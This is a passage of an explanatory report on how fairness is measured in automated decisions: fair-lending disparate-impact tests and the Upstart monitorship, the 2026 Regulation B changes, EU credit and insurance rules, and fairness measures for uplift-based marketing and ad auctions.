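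Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime when objective, verifiable facts already link that person to it. The Act classes other tools that law enforcement uses to assess the risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet extra requirements. Because the ban depends on the evidence behind a prediction, a tool that relied solely on profiling would be illegal even if its error rates were equal across groups.

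Most evaluators agree on how to test a score, and few people openly defend a score that means different things for different races. Evaluators have not agreed on how large a discrepancy should disqualify a tool, and PATTERN remains in use with differences of more than ten points. The choice of outcome is also unsettled, and so is whether courts should act on an accurate prediction when the errors fall more heavily on one group.

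## Has lending settled on a measure?

Many US lenders routinely test their credit models for discrimination, usually starting with the adverse impact ratio. No statute requires that ratio. Lenders adopted it from employment law to comply with two civil rights laws, and in 2026 federal agencies abandoned much of the legal theory behind it.

### How lenders test a model

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers every kind of credit, and the Fair Housing Act also covers home loans. Under both, a lender may not use race or sex as an input to a credit model, however well it predicts repayment. The lender also may not use a close proxy, usually a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it tracks a protected attribute. Standard examples are an applicant's immediate neighbourhood and preferred language.

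Removing these inputs does not remove the gaps between groups, so lenders also had to consider disparate impact. Federal regulators told lenders for decades that disparate impact applied to credit, but never prescribed a way to test for it. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), by the US civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, describes how lenders based their tests on the three stages of a disparate-impact case. They measure the gap in outcomes, check that the model serves a business need such as predicting default, and search for a less discriminatory alternative.

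Lenders measure the gap in approvals with the adverse impact ratio, which they calculate without adjusting for income or credit history. A low ratio may simply reflect real differences in ability to repay, so it is only a reason to look for a better model. Relman Colfax argues that adjusting for a credit score at this stage would assume that the score is justified, when another score might predict just as well with a smaller gap.

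Scores and interest rates are not yes/no decisions, so lenders compare averages using the standardized mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average for the protected group − average for the comparison group) / standard deviation among all applicants

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores or rates are spread. If a lender offers one group an average interest rate of 19% and another 17.5%, and the standard deviation is 6 points, the SMD is 0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation makes different scales comparable, but it also allows a lender whose prices vary a lot to have a larger gap at the same SMD. With a standard deviation of 12 points, an SMD of 0.25 would mean a gap of 3 points.

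Lenders need to check approvals and prices together, because a gap between groups can move from one to the other. A bank with a 15% cap on interest rates turns risky applicants away, while a bank with a 35% cap approves many of them at higher rates. The same risk model could therefore lead to a gap in approvals at the first bank and a gap in prices at the second.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

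Mortgage lenders have to collect data on applicants' race, but other lenders usually don't know an applicant's race. They often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses an applicant's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. In the version Relman Colfax used, an applicant with a 50% probability of being black and a 50% probability of being white counts as half an applicant in each group.

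These estimates can understate a gap. Suppose all applicants are either black or white, and a lender approves 47% of black applicants and 58% of white applicants, whatever their names and addresses. Half of the applicants have an 80% probability of being black, and the other half have a 20% probability. The lender would then estimate approval rates of 50.5% and 54.5%, because each estimated group includes many people from the other. The ratio of the two rates would be 0.93 instead of 0.81. The estimates can also overstate a gap against black applicants, if black applicants are approved more often than white applicants with similar names and addresses.

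### One search with numbers

Suppose the imaginary lender uses one cut-off for everyone and approves 58 of 100 applicants in group A and 47 of 100 in group B. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule. But many lenders use a stricter threshold of 0.90, so this lender looks for an alternative model. It retrains the model many times with different variables and settings, never using group membership as an input, and records the results. A repaid loan earns it 1 and a default costs it 2.

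| | Current model | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A (repay + default) | 58 (48 + 10) | 57 (48 + 9) | 56 (47 + 9) | 55 (45 + 10) |
| Approved in B (repay + default) | 47 (32 + 15) | 48 (32 + 16) | 51 (34 + 17) | 54 (34 + 20) |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 78%, 85% | 75%, 85% |
| Profit | 30 | 30 | 29 | 19 |

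Model X does not reduce profit, so the lender would find it hard to justify keeping the current model. Model Y reduces profit by 3% and brings the ratio above 0.90. Model Z nearly equalizes approvals, but profit falls by more than a third. If the lender accepts no loss of profit, it will choose X and stay below its own threshold, but if it accepts a loss of up to 5%, it can choose Y.

Which model counts as less discriminatory also depends on the measure. The current model already has equal true positive rates, so a lender aiming for equal opportunity would have no gap to reduce. Y is worse by that standard, because under Y creditworthy applicants in A are less likely to get a loan than those in B.

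The economists Spencer Caro and Scott Nelson are among the researchers who argue that approval parity is too narrow a test. The step from Y to Z gives one reason to agree with them. Group B gets three more loans, which improves the ratio, so a lender that looked only at approvals would count the change as progress. But the number of borrowers in B who repay stays at 34, while the number who default rises from 17 to 20.

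### What the Upstart monitor found

The best public account of a real search concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to price and approve personal loans for banks. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, warned that Upstart's use of applicants' education data could disadvantage people of colour. Upstart agreed with the groups to appoint the firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, and gave it access to Upstart's data.

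Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority racial group. Suppose graduates of these colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. If graduates of one of these colleges earn $44,000, that is 10% above the average for its group, so the college counts the same as one in the other group whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment resembles Binns's example of adding points to the test scores of a disadvantaged group and has the same weakness, because it treats every graduate of a college alike.

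The monitor chose two thresholds for starting a search: an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for approvals and an SMD above 0.30 for interest rates. The gap also had to be statistically significant. Relman Colfax says many financial institutions use these thresholds. It defends the stricter threshold for approvals by arguing that a lender can change and retest an automated model far more easily than an employer can revise a typical hiring test.

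A threshold also prevents a trivial loss for one group from blocking a large gain for another. In the monitor's example, an alternative model raises the ratio for black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every decline counted, the lender might have to reject that model.

In data from early 2021, only black applicants had an approval ratio below 0.90. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced somewhat worse interest rates, but none of these gaps exceeded an SMD of 0.30. The approval ratio for black applicants was still below 0.90 in early 2022. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information, so outsiders can't tell whether the ratio was 0.89 or much lower.

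Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes the search for an alternative model. The monitor's team tried many combinations of variables and settings, discarded most of the resulting models, and focused on two.

| Change from the current model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, on Upstart's own scale | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
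| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for black applicants, and Model 4 brought every group the monitor tested to at least 0.90. Upstart would have earned more under either model because it collects a fee for each loan, while its partners would have borne the losses. The profit estimates assume that the current model predicts repayment perfectly, which the monitor knew to be false. In a separate test, Model 2 was about as good as the current model at predicting default. It did worse on Upstart's broader accuracy measure, which also covers early repayment.

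The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore made a recommendation about method instead, and the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy loss to allow in a future alternative.

### How much accuracy can an alternative lose?

Both sides accepted that a model's measured accuracy varies from one batch of loans to another. The monitor used this variation to set a tolerance. It estimated that the current model's average error had a standard error of 10 points, meaning the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. It treated any alternative in that range as good enough, so Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Upstart instead compares two models on the same loans and asks whether the difference could be due to chance.

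These approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the current model's errors on five batches of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 points, and an alternative's errors on the same batches are 484, 496, 505, 514 and 526. The averages are 500 and 505. The standard error of the current model's average is about 7 points, so the monitor would accept the alternative. But the alternative does worse on every batch, by 4 to 6 points, and the standard error of the average difference is about 0.4. Upstart would conclude the alternative is less accurate and reject it.

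Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether an alternative is less accurate. But under the official commentary on the credit rules, the question was whether another method could "reasonably" serve the lender's need as well, so a small but certain loss might be acceptable. The monitor also ran a test on older loans, in which an alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the period used to train both, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in accuracy can disappear once a lender uses a model on new applicants. The evidence is weak, though, because the monitor had to use a simplified model and had chosen which variables to drop using data that included the later loans.

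The monitor's tolerance is also flawed, because it depends on how much data the lender uses to test its model. Relman Colfax acknowledges that with 15 batches instead of 5, the range would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would only just pass. With enough data the tolerance would approach zero, even though the alternative would cost the lender no more than before. A limit on lost profit would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to choose the limit. Some lenders already limit how much accuracy they will give up, for example to a 5% drop in a standard statistic, without claiming that the law requires that number.

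According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but rejected the tolerance for lost accuracy. It argued that its business depends on making the most accurate predictions possible and that its investors are highly sensitive to errors. The monitor replied that developers optimize the current model for a particular accuracy measure, so alternatives usually score a little worse on it. A lender that accepts no loss would therefore rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing could become "window-dressing".

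Upstart says its approach can still reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not verify this. Even this one company uses more than one measure to decide when to act. It separately checks whether its model overpredicts default for a protected group, which is a test of calibration. It planned to use its newest search technique only when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80 or when a gap in approvals came with overprediction.

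### How often do better alternatives exist?

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more exhaustive search. It considers all models that add up an applicant's features using fixed weights, and looks for the one with the smallest gap in false negative rates. It therefore aims at equal opportunity rather than equal approval rates. The alternative must also do at least as well as the current model on both overall error rates. If no such alternative exists for that type of model and dataset, the search can prove it, which would help a lender accused of not looking hard enough.

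They ran 18 audits, using three public datasets, two kinds of current model and three scenarios, such as a lender tightening its standards. In every audit, they found a model with a smaller gap. In one audit of data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the gap between applicants with short and longer credit histories fell from 13.9 to 3.3 points, and both overall error rates also fell slightly.

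This result probably makes alternatives look easier to find than they are. Gillis and colleagues compared each alternative with the current model on the same data they had used to fit the alternative, while the current model had been trained on other data. In some audits of the German Credit Dataset, where the alternative was fitted to only about 200 people, it refused no creditworthy applicants, which is unlikely to hold for new applicants. When the researchers checked all the alternatives on fresh data, the improvement held in 15 of the 18 cases.

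They also had to relax the accuracy requirement slightly when the current model was a random forest, a more complex type of model. Without that allowance, they found no acceptable alternative in the German data. The FICO comparison does not involve a protected attribute either, although people with little credit history are more likely to be black or Hispanic. The study makes a good case for searching for alternative models, but a bank can't use it to estimate how far it could reduce a racial gap.

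In 2023 FinRegLab, a US research organisation, published a study of machine-learning credit models that it had conducted with researchers at Stanford. The researchers found that automated searches gave lenders a better range of options than the traditional practice of dropping a few suspect variables, because they reduced gaps more and lost less accuracy. A lender that tries only the traditional method may therefore wrongly conclude that no good alternative exists.

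### The 2026 change to Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had included an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. The amendments took effect on 21 July, and the CFPB (2026) presents them as clarifying what the Act requires.

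The agency lists three changes in *12 CFR Part 1002*. It removed the effects test and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which mainly affects advertising. It also prohibited the use of race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) notes that the new restrictions apply to for-profit programmes. Upstart had proposed a special purpose credit programme during the monitorship, with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants.

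The CFPB bases its legal argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which only forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on a prohibited basis. By contrast, Title VII forbids employers to limit or classify workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status because of race or sex, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable for such reasons. The Supreme Court relied on this language when it allowed disparate-impact claims under those two statutes. The CFPB concludes from this difference that Congress meant the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to ban different treatment, not neutral practices with unequal effects.

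Opponents rely more on history. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* points out that the old regulation cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test. The centre says Congress, courts and regulators had consistently supported that reading for 50 years. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments and says most opposed the rule. According to Orrick, the opponents included consumer advocates, state attorneys general and members of Congress. The CFPB nevertheless adopted the rule as it had proposed it in November 2025, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

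The CFPB's textual argument is serious, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. But lower courts have allowed them, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. They could therefore reject the new rule without having to follow the old one. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* advises clients that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

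The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October to block all three changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second lawsuit against the rule. Filing a lawsuit does not suspend a regulation, so lenders can follow the new version unless a court blocks it.

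### What still gives lenders a reason to test

The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing disparate-impact claims under that law still stands, and a federal agency cannot overrule it by regulation, so mortgage lenders still face such claims from borrowers. The federal position is much less certain for car loans, credit cards and personal loans like those on Upstart's platform.

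State law can fill part of the gap. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over claims that its underwriting model harmed black and Hispanic applicants. One disputed input was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which raised a similar concern to Upstart's use of education data. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair disparities. A national lender may find it simpler to run such tests everywhere than to keep separate models for states that require testing.

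Lenders also have reason for caution because borrowers and regulators generally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A model used in 2026 could therefore come before a court under a different administration. If that court finds that the Act always covered disparate impact, the lender may regret having stopped its tests. The CFPB's rule would give the lender a defence for the period when it relied on the rule in good faith, but not against state-law claims.

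Other incentives push lenders to do less. The CFPB expects the rule to reduce lenders' compliance burden and legal exposure but lacks the data to say by how much, according to GAO. The Justice Department's strict view of race-neutral changes also makes the search look risky, because a lender that chose Model Y to narrow a racial gap might have to defend itself against a disparate treatment claim. Lenders rarely publish their internal tests, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether they have cut back since July.

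### Credit scoring in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Providers will have to manage risks, check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and design their systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders that use these systems will have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. As with other high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify a fairness measure or a threshold like 0.80 or 0.90.

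EU discrimination law is clearer when a lender uses a protected attribute directly. In 2018, Finland's anti-discrimination tribunal ruled on a company's refusal to give a man credit for an online purchase. The company's scoring system used his sex, first language, age and place of residence, and would have approved him if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal ordered the company to stop using this method and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. It did not need to choose a group fairness measure, because the company scored people differently on prohibited grounds.

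The harder case is a score that uses only neutral inputs but still leads the lender to approve fewer people from one ethnic group. The lender must justify this disadvantage under the general rules on indirect discrimination. It may also have trouble measuring the disadvantage, because European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The AI Act allows providers to process such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias. This lets them calculate a fairness measure, but the provision doesn't specify which one to use.

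### Insurance starts from risk

Even within finance, insurance and lending can follow different fairness rules. US states generally forbid insurance rates that are "unfairly discriminatory", which insurers have traditionally understood to mean charging different prices to people with the same expected cost. On that reading, charging different prices for different risks is fair, even if the prices follow a protected attribute. Most states let car insurers consider a driver's sex, though a few, including California, do not. Federal law forbids banks to consider a borrower's sex when setting the interest rate on a car loan.

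Risk-based pricing resembles calibration. Suppose male drivers cost an insurer €600 a year on average and female drivers €400. An insurer that knows nothing else about them meets this standard if it charges each group its average cost. If it has equal numbers of men and women and charges everyone €500, it still covers its costs, but each woman pays €100 more than her group's average cost and each man €100 less than his. The insurer cannot charge both groups the same price and also match each group's costs, much as equal approval rates and calibration conflict in lending.

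EU law once allowed member states to let insurers price by sex if accurate statistics supported the difference. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, effective December 2012. The Court held that an exception with no time limit was incompatible with the goal of equal treatment between women and men. It did not dispute that sex could predict claims, so better statistics would not have changed the ruling.

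A single price can also change who buys insurance. If some women in the example decide that €500 is too much and leave, so that men make up 60% of customers, the insurer's average cost rises to €520. This is less of a problem for compulsory car insurance than for products people can do without.

The ban covers the use of sex itself but does not require men and women to pay the same on average. In guidelines issued after the judgment, the European Commission accepted that insurers could still charge more for cars with powerful engines, even if men are more likely to drive them. It did not accept factors that serve only as a stand-in for sex, such as a driver's height or weight.

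## Why is there no agreed measure in marketing?

A shop that decides who gets a coupon lacks the shared starting points that lending has. Banks and regulators disagree about which gaps between groups matter, but they agree that applicants usually want the loan and that a good decision is one where the borrower repays. The bank also eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid.

One reason is that marketing has no accepted notion of a deserving customer. In lending, equal opportunity protects applicants who would repay, and most people would agree that such applicants have some claim to credit. The nearest equivalent in marketing is a customer who would respond to an offer, but it is hard to see why that should entitle them to receive it.

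The same offer may also be good for one person and bad for another. An email about a betting site might be welcome to one reader, junk to another and a danger to a third who is trying to stop gambling. And people want different things, often for good reasons. A maker of hearing aids that advertised equally to every age group would waste most of its budget, and few 25-year-olds would mind not getting the ads.

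Firms can't check their marketing decisions the way banks can check their loans. A marketer wants to predict uplift, the change in a customer's behaviour that an advertisement or offer causes. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Kadıoğlu and Michalský, 2024) describes four types of customer. Persuadables buy only if they get the offer, sure things buy anyway, lost causes never buy, and do-not-disturbs buy unless the firm contacts them. The firm wants to reach the persuadables, but it never sees the same customer with and without the offer, so it can't confirm anyone's type even afterwards. It often doesn't know its customers' race or other protected attributes either.

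### One coupon campaign

Suppose a shop has 1,000 customers in each of two groups, A and B, and knows every customer's type. Group A has 400 persuadables, 300 sure things and 300 lost causes. Group B has 200 persuadables, 500 sure things and 300 lost causes. The product costs 10, and a coupon takes off 2. The most profitable plan is to send coupons only to persuadables. The table compares this plan with two others that give each group the same number of coupons, with the additional coupons for B going to sure things.

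| Group A, group B | Persuadables only | Same 600 coupons, split equally | 200 more coupons for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who get a coupon | 40%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 40%, 40% |
| Persuadables who get one (true positive rate) | 100%, 100% | 75%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Others who get one (false positive rate) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 12.5% | 0%, 25% |
| Coupons that win a sale (precision) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 67% | 100%, 50% |
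| Customers who buy | 70%, 70% | 60%, 70% | 70%, 70% |
| Average price paid | 8.86, 9.43 | 9.00, 9.14 | 8.86, 8.86 |
| Total revenue | 12,800 | 11,800 | 12,400 |

Under the first plan the shop's predictions are perfect, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. The same share of each group ends up with the product. But customers in B are half as likely to get a coupon, an adverse impact ratio of 0.5, and buyers in B pay about 6% more on average. The plan looks fine to someone who sees the coupon as a chance to buy the product, but anyone who sees it as money will notice that the shop gave away 800 in A and 400 in B.

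Splitting the same 600 coupons equally achieves demographic parity, but 100 persuadables in A then go without the product and the groups no longer buy at the same rate. The third plan equalizes coupons, purchases and prices, and costs the shop only 3% of its revenue. However, half of B's coupons go to people who would have paid full price, so equalized odds and predictive parity fail. The shop could also achieve demographic parity for little more than the cost of postage by sending the extra coupons to 200 lost causes in B, who won't use them.

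None of these measures captures the sure things' complaint. A persuadable won't pay 10 but will pay 8, so the coupon is worth at most 2 to them and usually less. A sure thing would save the full 2. The shop therefore withholds coupons from the people who would gain most from them, and its most reliable customers pay the most. Group B's average price is higher because it has more of those customers.

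### The same campaign for a costly loan

If the coupon were instead an advertisement for a very expensive loan, and the numbers of people stayed the same, 400 people in group A and 200 in group B would borrow only if they saw it. Every rate in the first column would be unchanged, apart from the price. If each borrower ended up 300 worse off than without the loan, the advertisement would cost group A 120,000 and group B 60,000.

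Because the loans are bad, the group that sees fewer advertisements is now better off. If the lender reaches everyone whom an advertisement can persuade to borrow, 70% of each group takes the loan, compared with 30% of group A and 50% of group B without the advertisement. An auditor who looked only at the final outcomes would credit the campaign with closing a gap, though it did so by leading a larger share of group A than of group B into bad loans.

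Lenders borrowed a rule from employment law that treats a low selection rate as a warning sign. The rule works because people generally want jobs and loans. In marketing, a high rate can be the warning sign. In 2024, for example, the US Surgeon General concluded that tobacco marketing is more common in neighbourhoods where more of the residents are black or have low incomes. So somebody has to decide whether an offer helps or harms people before anyone can interpret a gap in who receives it, and for products such as credit or alcohol the answer differs from person to person.

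### Checking uplift without knowing who was persuadable

A real shop does not know anyone's type, so it runs an experiment. It sends a coupon to a random half of each group. In group A, 350 of the 500 people with a coupon buy, compared with 150 of the 500 without one, so the average uplift is 40 percentage points. In group B, the figures are 350 and 250, so the average uplift is 20 points.

The experiment measures each group's average uplift, but it doesn't show who the persuadables are or how many there are. The uplift of 40 points is the share of persuadables minus the share of do-not-disturbs. If 5% of group A were do-not-disturbs, 45% persuadables and 25% sure things, the results would be the same. The shop therefore can't calculate the true positive rate for either group unless it assumes that coupons never deter anyone from buying. Of six common group measures that Kadıoğlu and Michalský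 list, only the difference and the ratio between selection rates don't need the missing labels.

They propose to fill in the labels with estimates. The firm starts with two models, one predicting whether a customer will buy with the offer and the other whether they will buy without it. After the campaign, it combines these predictions with what customers did. If a customer got the offer and bought, and the second model gave a 30% chance of buying without it, the estimated uplift is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If a customer bought without the offer, and the first model gave a 60% chance of buying with it, the estimate is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The firm ranks everyone by this estimate and treats those at the top as the people who should have got the offer.

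Kadıoğlu and Michalský tried this on public data from Starbucks covering 17,000 customers and ten campaigns. When offers went to the top 10%, the uplift model for one campaign selected women 1.9 times as often as men, and people with high incomes 2.7 times as often as people with lower ones. The model for another campaign selected men and people with lower incomes more often. But after estimating labels, they found that the gaps in true and false positive rates were all less than 20 points, which they say increases confidence in the model.

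This should raise confidence only slightly. If a firm selects 10% of customers from two groups of equal size, it could send every offer to one group and the selection rates would differ by only 20 points. A gap in false positive rates is nearly as hard to detect with a 20-point tolerance. The estimated labels also inherit the errors of the uplift models, and in nine of the ten campaigns, targeting customers with the models earned less than sending no offers at all. Kadıoğlu and Michalský say they wanted to demonstrate the method, not build the best model.

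Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, propose a more modest check that needs no labels for individuals. It compares the average uplift a model predicts for a group with that group's average uplift in a randomized experiment. If the coupon model's predictions averaged 34 points in A and 26 in B, they would be 6 points too low for A and 6 too high for B. A shop with a limited number of coupons might then send too few to A.

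Such errors can arise even when the experiment is sound and the model suits the data, partly because models are trained for accuracy across all customers, not within each group. Adding the group as an input, or training a separate model for each group, does not reliably remove them. Subtracting the whole estimated error is not always wise either, because in a small group the estimate may be mostly noise, and correcting for noise can make the groups' errors more unequal. Persson and colleagues therefore subtract only a fraction of the estimated error, depending on how strong the evidence of an error is. They tested the method on experiments at a large online travel platform.

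This is the closest thing uplift modelling has to calibration within groups, although it applies to a group's average rather than to each score. Persson and colleagues do not present it as a fairness measure, and a model can meet it even when the groups are treated very differently. In the coupon example, the shop's predictions were exactly right, and it still sent twice as many coupons to A. Persson and colleagues also find that correcting the predictions can change who gets an offer and reduce profit, since the firm may move away from a profitable ranking of individuals.

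### Giving each group the same offers

Other researchers try to make offers at equal rates across groups, which amounts to demographic parity. In *Eliminating Unintended Bias in Personalized Policies Using Bias-Eliminating Adapted Trees (BEAT)*, Ascarza and Israeli (2022) warn that deleting race or sex from the data often makes matters worse, because the bias remains but the firm can no longer detect it.

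Ascarza and Israeli's method, BEAT, adapts a common type of uplift model, which repeatedly splits customers into smaller groups that respond differently to an offer. An ordinary model might split on how often people visit the shop, even if that also separates older customers from younger ones. BEAT uses only differences in response that are unrelated to the protected attributes, and the firm can still personalize its offers based on those. Ascarza and Israeli tested it in simulations and in an online experiment with 3,146 participants.

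How much a firm loses depends on how strongly customers' responses to an offer correlate with the protected attribute. In the coupon example the correlation is strong. If the shop keeps to 600 coupons and balances its offers, its best possible result is shown in the second column of the table, where it misses out on 100 sales to persuadables in A. BEAT might not achieve even that result, because a real model would also make mistakes within each group.

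A firm can instead decide how large a gap it will accept and build that limit into its targeting. Lu, Simester and Zhu (2023), in *Optimizing Scalable Targeted Marketing Policies with Constraints*, which *Marketing Science* published in 2025, formulate targeting as the problem of maximizing

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

where pᵢⱼ is the expected profit from taking action j with customer i, and xᵢⱼ records whether the firm takes it. The firm then adds constraints. Some limit the number of actions, such as how many catalogues it can afford to send. Others require similar treatment, for example that no postal area with many households from a protected group receives far fewer discounts than other areas. Lu and colleagues applied the method to a field experiment by a US wholesale club with over two million customers and six options, including doing nothing.

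Their advance is in computation, since standard methods struggle with so many customers and constraints. They take no position on which fairness measure to choose, noting that the definitions are "many and varied". But a firm that uses such a method can at least see what each constraint would cost.

If the coupon shop wants to meet the four-fifths rule but can't print more coupons, it has to move 67 of them from persuadables in A to sure things in B. Each move loses a sale worth 8 and gives away a discount of 2, so the total cost is 670, or about 5% of revenue. If the shop can print more, it needs only 120 extra coupons for B, at a cost of 240. When a firm says fairness is too expensive, the high cost may come from its fixed coupon budget.

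### Giving each group the same result

Equal offers don't ensure equal use, because people can ignore them. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, studies this problem for decision-makers who can recommend a treatment but cannot make anyone take it. Idan and Li (2025), in *Responsible Uplift Modeling*, apply a similar idea to marketing and argue that firms should equalize final outcomes:

P(buys | campaign, A) = P(buys | campaign, B)

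In one invented example, Amazon gives a $20 voucher for Whole Foods, a premium grocery chain it owns, to everyone who signs up for a new service. Amazon offers the voucher to black and other customers at equal rates, but many black neighbourhoods have no premium grocery shop. The voucher is worth less to people there, so fewer of them sign up.

Idan and Li's model is a neural network that predicts what each customer will do with and without an offer. During training, it incurs a penalty when the predicted outcomes differ between groups. They tested it on marketing data from Ascarza and Israeli's work, with sex as the protected attribute. Adding the penalty reduced the imbalance between the sexes among people who chose the promoted brand from 0.26 to 0.06, or roughly from a 63–37 split to 53–47. The share of participants who chose the brand fell only from 60% to 59%. These results are encouraging,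 but they come from one campaign, and the researchers estimated them from existing data instead of running the new policy.

One objection to requiring equal sales across groups is that customers choose differently, and a firm isn't responsible for their tastes. Idan and Li reply that a firm could otherwise exclude a group while appearing neutral, by picking an offer it knows that group won't use. This reply works well for the grocery voucher but badly for hearing aids, where equal sales would require pressuring people who hear well to buy them. Both cases look the same in the formula, so the firm still has to find out why one group buys less.

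The two approaches can also conflict. If the coupon shop targets only persuadables, it meets Idan and Li's condition but not the balance that Ascarza and Israeli want. If it splits the 600 coupons equally, it achieves that balance but fails Idan and Li's condition.

### Measures that take account of what people want

Some computer scientists think a fair system should let people's preferences justify differences in treatment. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Informed Fairness*, give the example of a university that assigns students to job interviews. Three equally qualified students each prefer a different employer. Individual fairness requires similar treatment for similar people, so all three must have about the same chance of each interview. The university therefore cannot give each student their first choice, although nobody would object.

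If three students each have a different first choice, and value it at 1 and anything else at 0, giving everyone their first choice is worth 3 in total. Giving all three the same lottery is worth only 1 on average. With 100 students and 100 different first choices, the totals would be 100 and 1. Individual fairness can also hurt a minority, because one way to treat everyone alike is to give everyone what the majority likes.

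Envy-freeness, an older idea from economics, requires that nobody prefers someone else's outcome to their own. It lets the three students have their first choices, but it is too strict in other ways. If a fourth student with much worse grades wants the same interview as the first, the university can't give it to the first student alone.

Preference-informed fairness combines the two ideas. For any two people i and j, let π(i) and π(j) be what they receive. There must be some alternative p that i could have received such that

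D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p

D is the distance between two treatments and d is the distance between two people, as in individual fairness. Person i gets either something close enough to what j gets, or something i likes at least as well. The three students can have their first choices, and the university can turn down the fourth because his grades make him different enough. Every policy that satisfies individual fairness or envy-freeness also satisfies this condition.

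The coupon shop fails envy-freeness because all 800 sure things would like a coupon. Whether it satisfies preference-informed fairness depends on the similarity metric d. The shop would say that sure things and persuadables are different, since that difference is its reason for targeting. A sure thing might say that they are both customers who want the same product. Their disagreement about who deserves a coupon is therefore also a disagreement about d.

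Researchers have adapted these ideas to advertising in several ways. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (Verma, Gao and Shah, 2020) collects 25 fairness definitions for search, recommendation, advertising and online marketplaces, without arguing for any of them. One of the advertising definitions, compositional fairness, allows users to see different categories of advertisement, but not a different mix within a category. A user who likes travel and hates cars can see more travel advertisements, but two similar users who both want travel advertisements should see the same mix of cheap and expensive hotels.

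All these measures assume that what people want is good for them. Someone deep in debt may want to see an advertisement for an expensive loan, and a platform that showed it would satisfy their preferences. Platforms also tend to infer preferences from past clicks, which don't capture interest in advertisements people never saw.

### Auctions that magnify small differences

An advertiser can target a balanced audience and still reach an unbalanced one, because the platform automatically chooses who in that audience sees the advertisement. This step is called ad delivery. Platforms usually hold an auction for each ad space, and the highest bid wins, with some adjustments.

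Chawla and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality*, show how an ad auction can turn tiny differences in bids into large differences in the ads people see. Suppose a furniture shop bids 1.05 to reach Ann and 1.00 to reach Beth, who is similar in most respects, while a casino bids 1.00 for Ann and 1.05 for Beth. Each advertiser treats the two women almost alike, but because the highest bid wins, Ann sees only the furniture ad and Beth sees only the casino ad.

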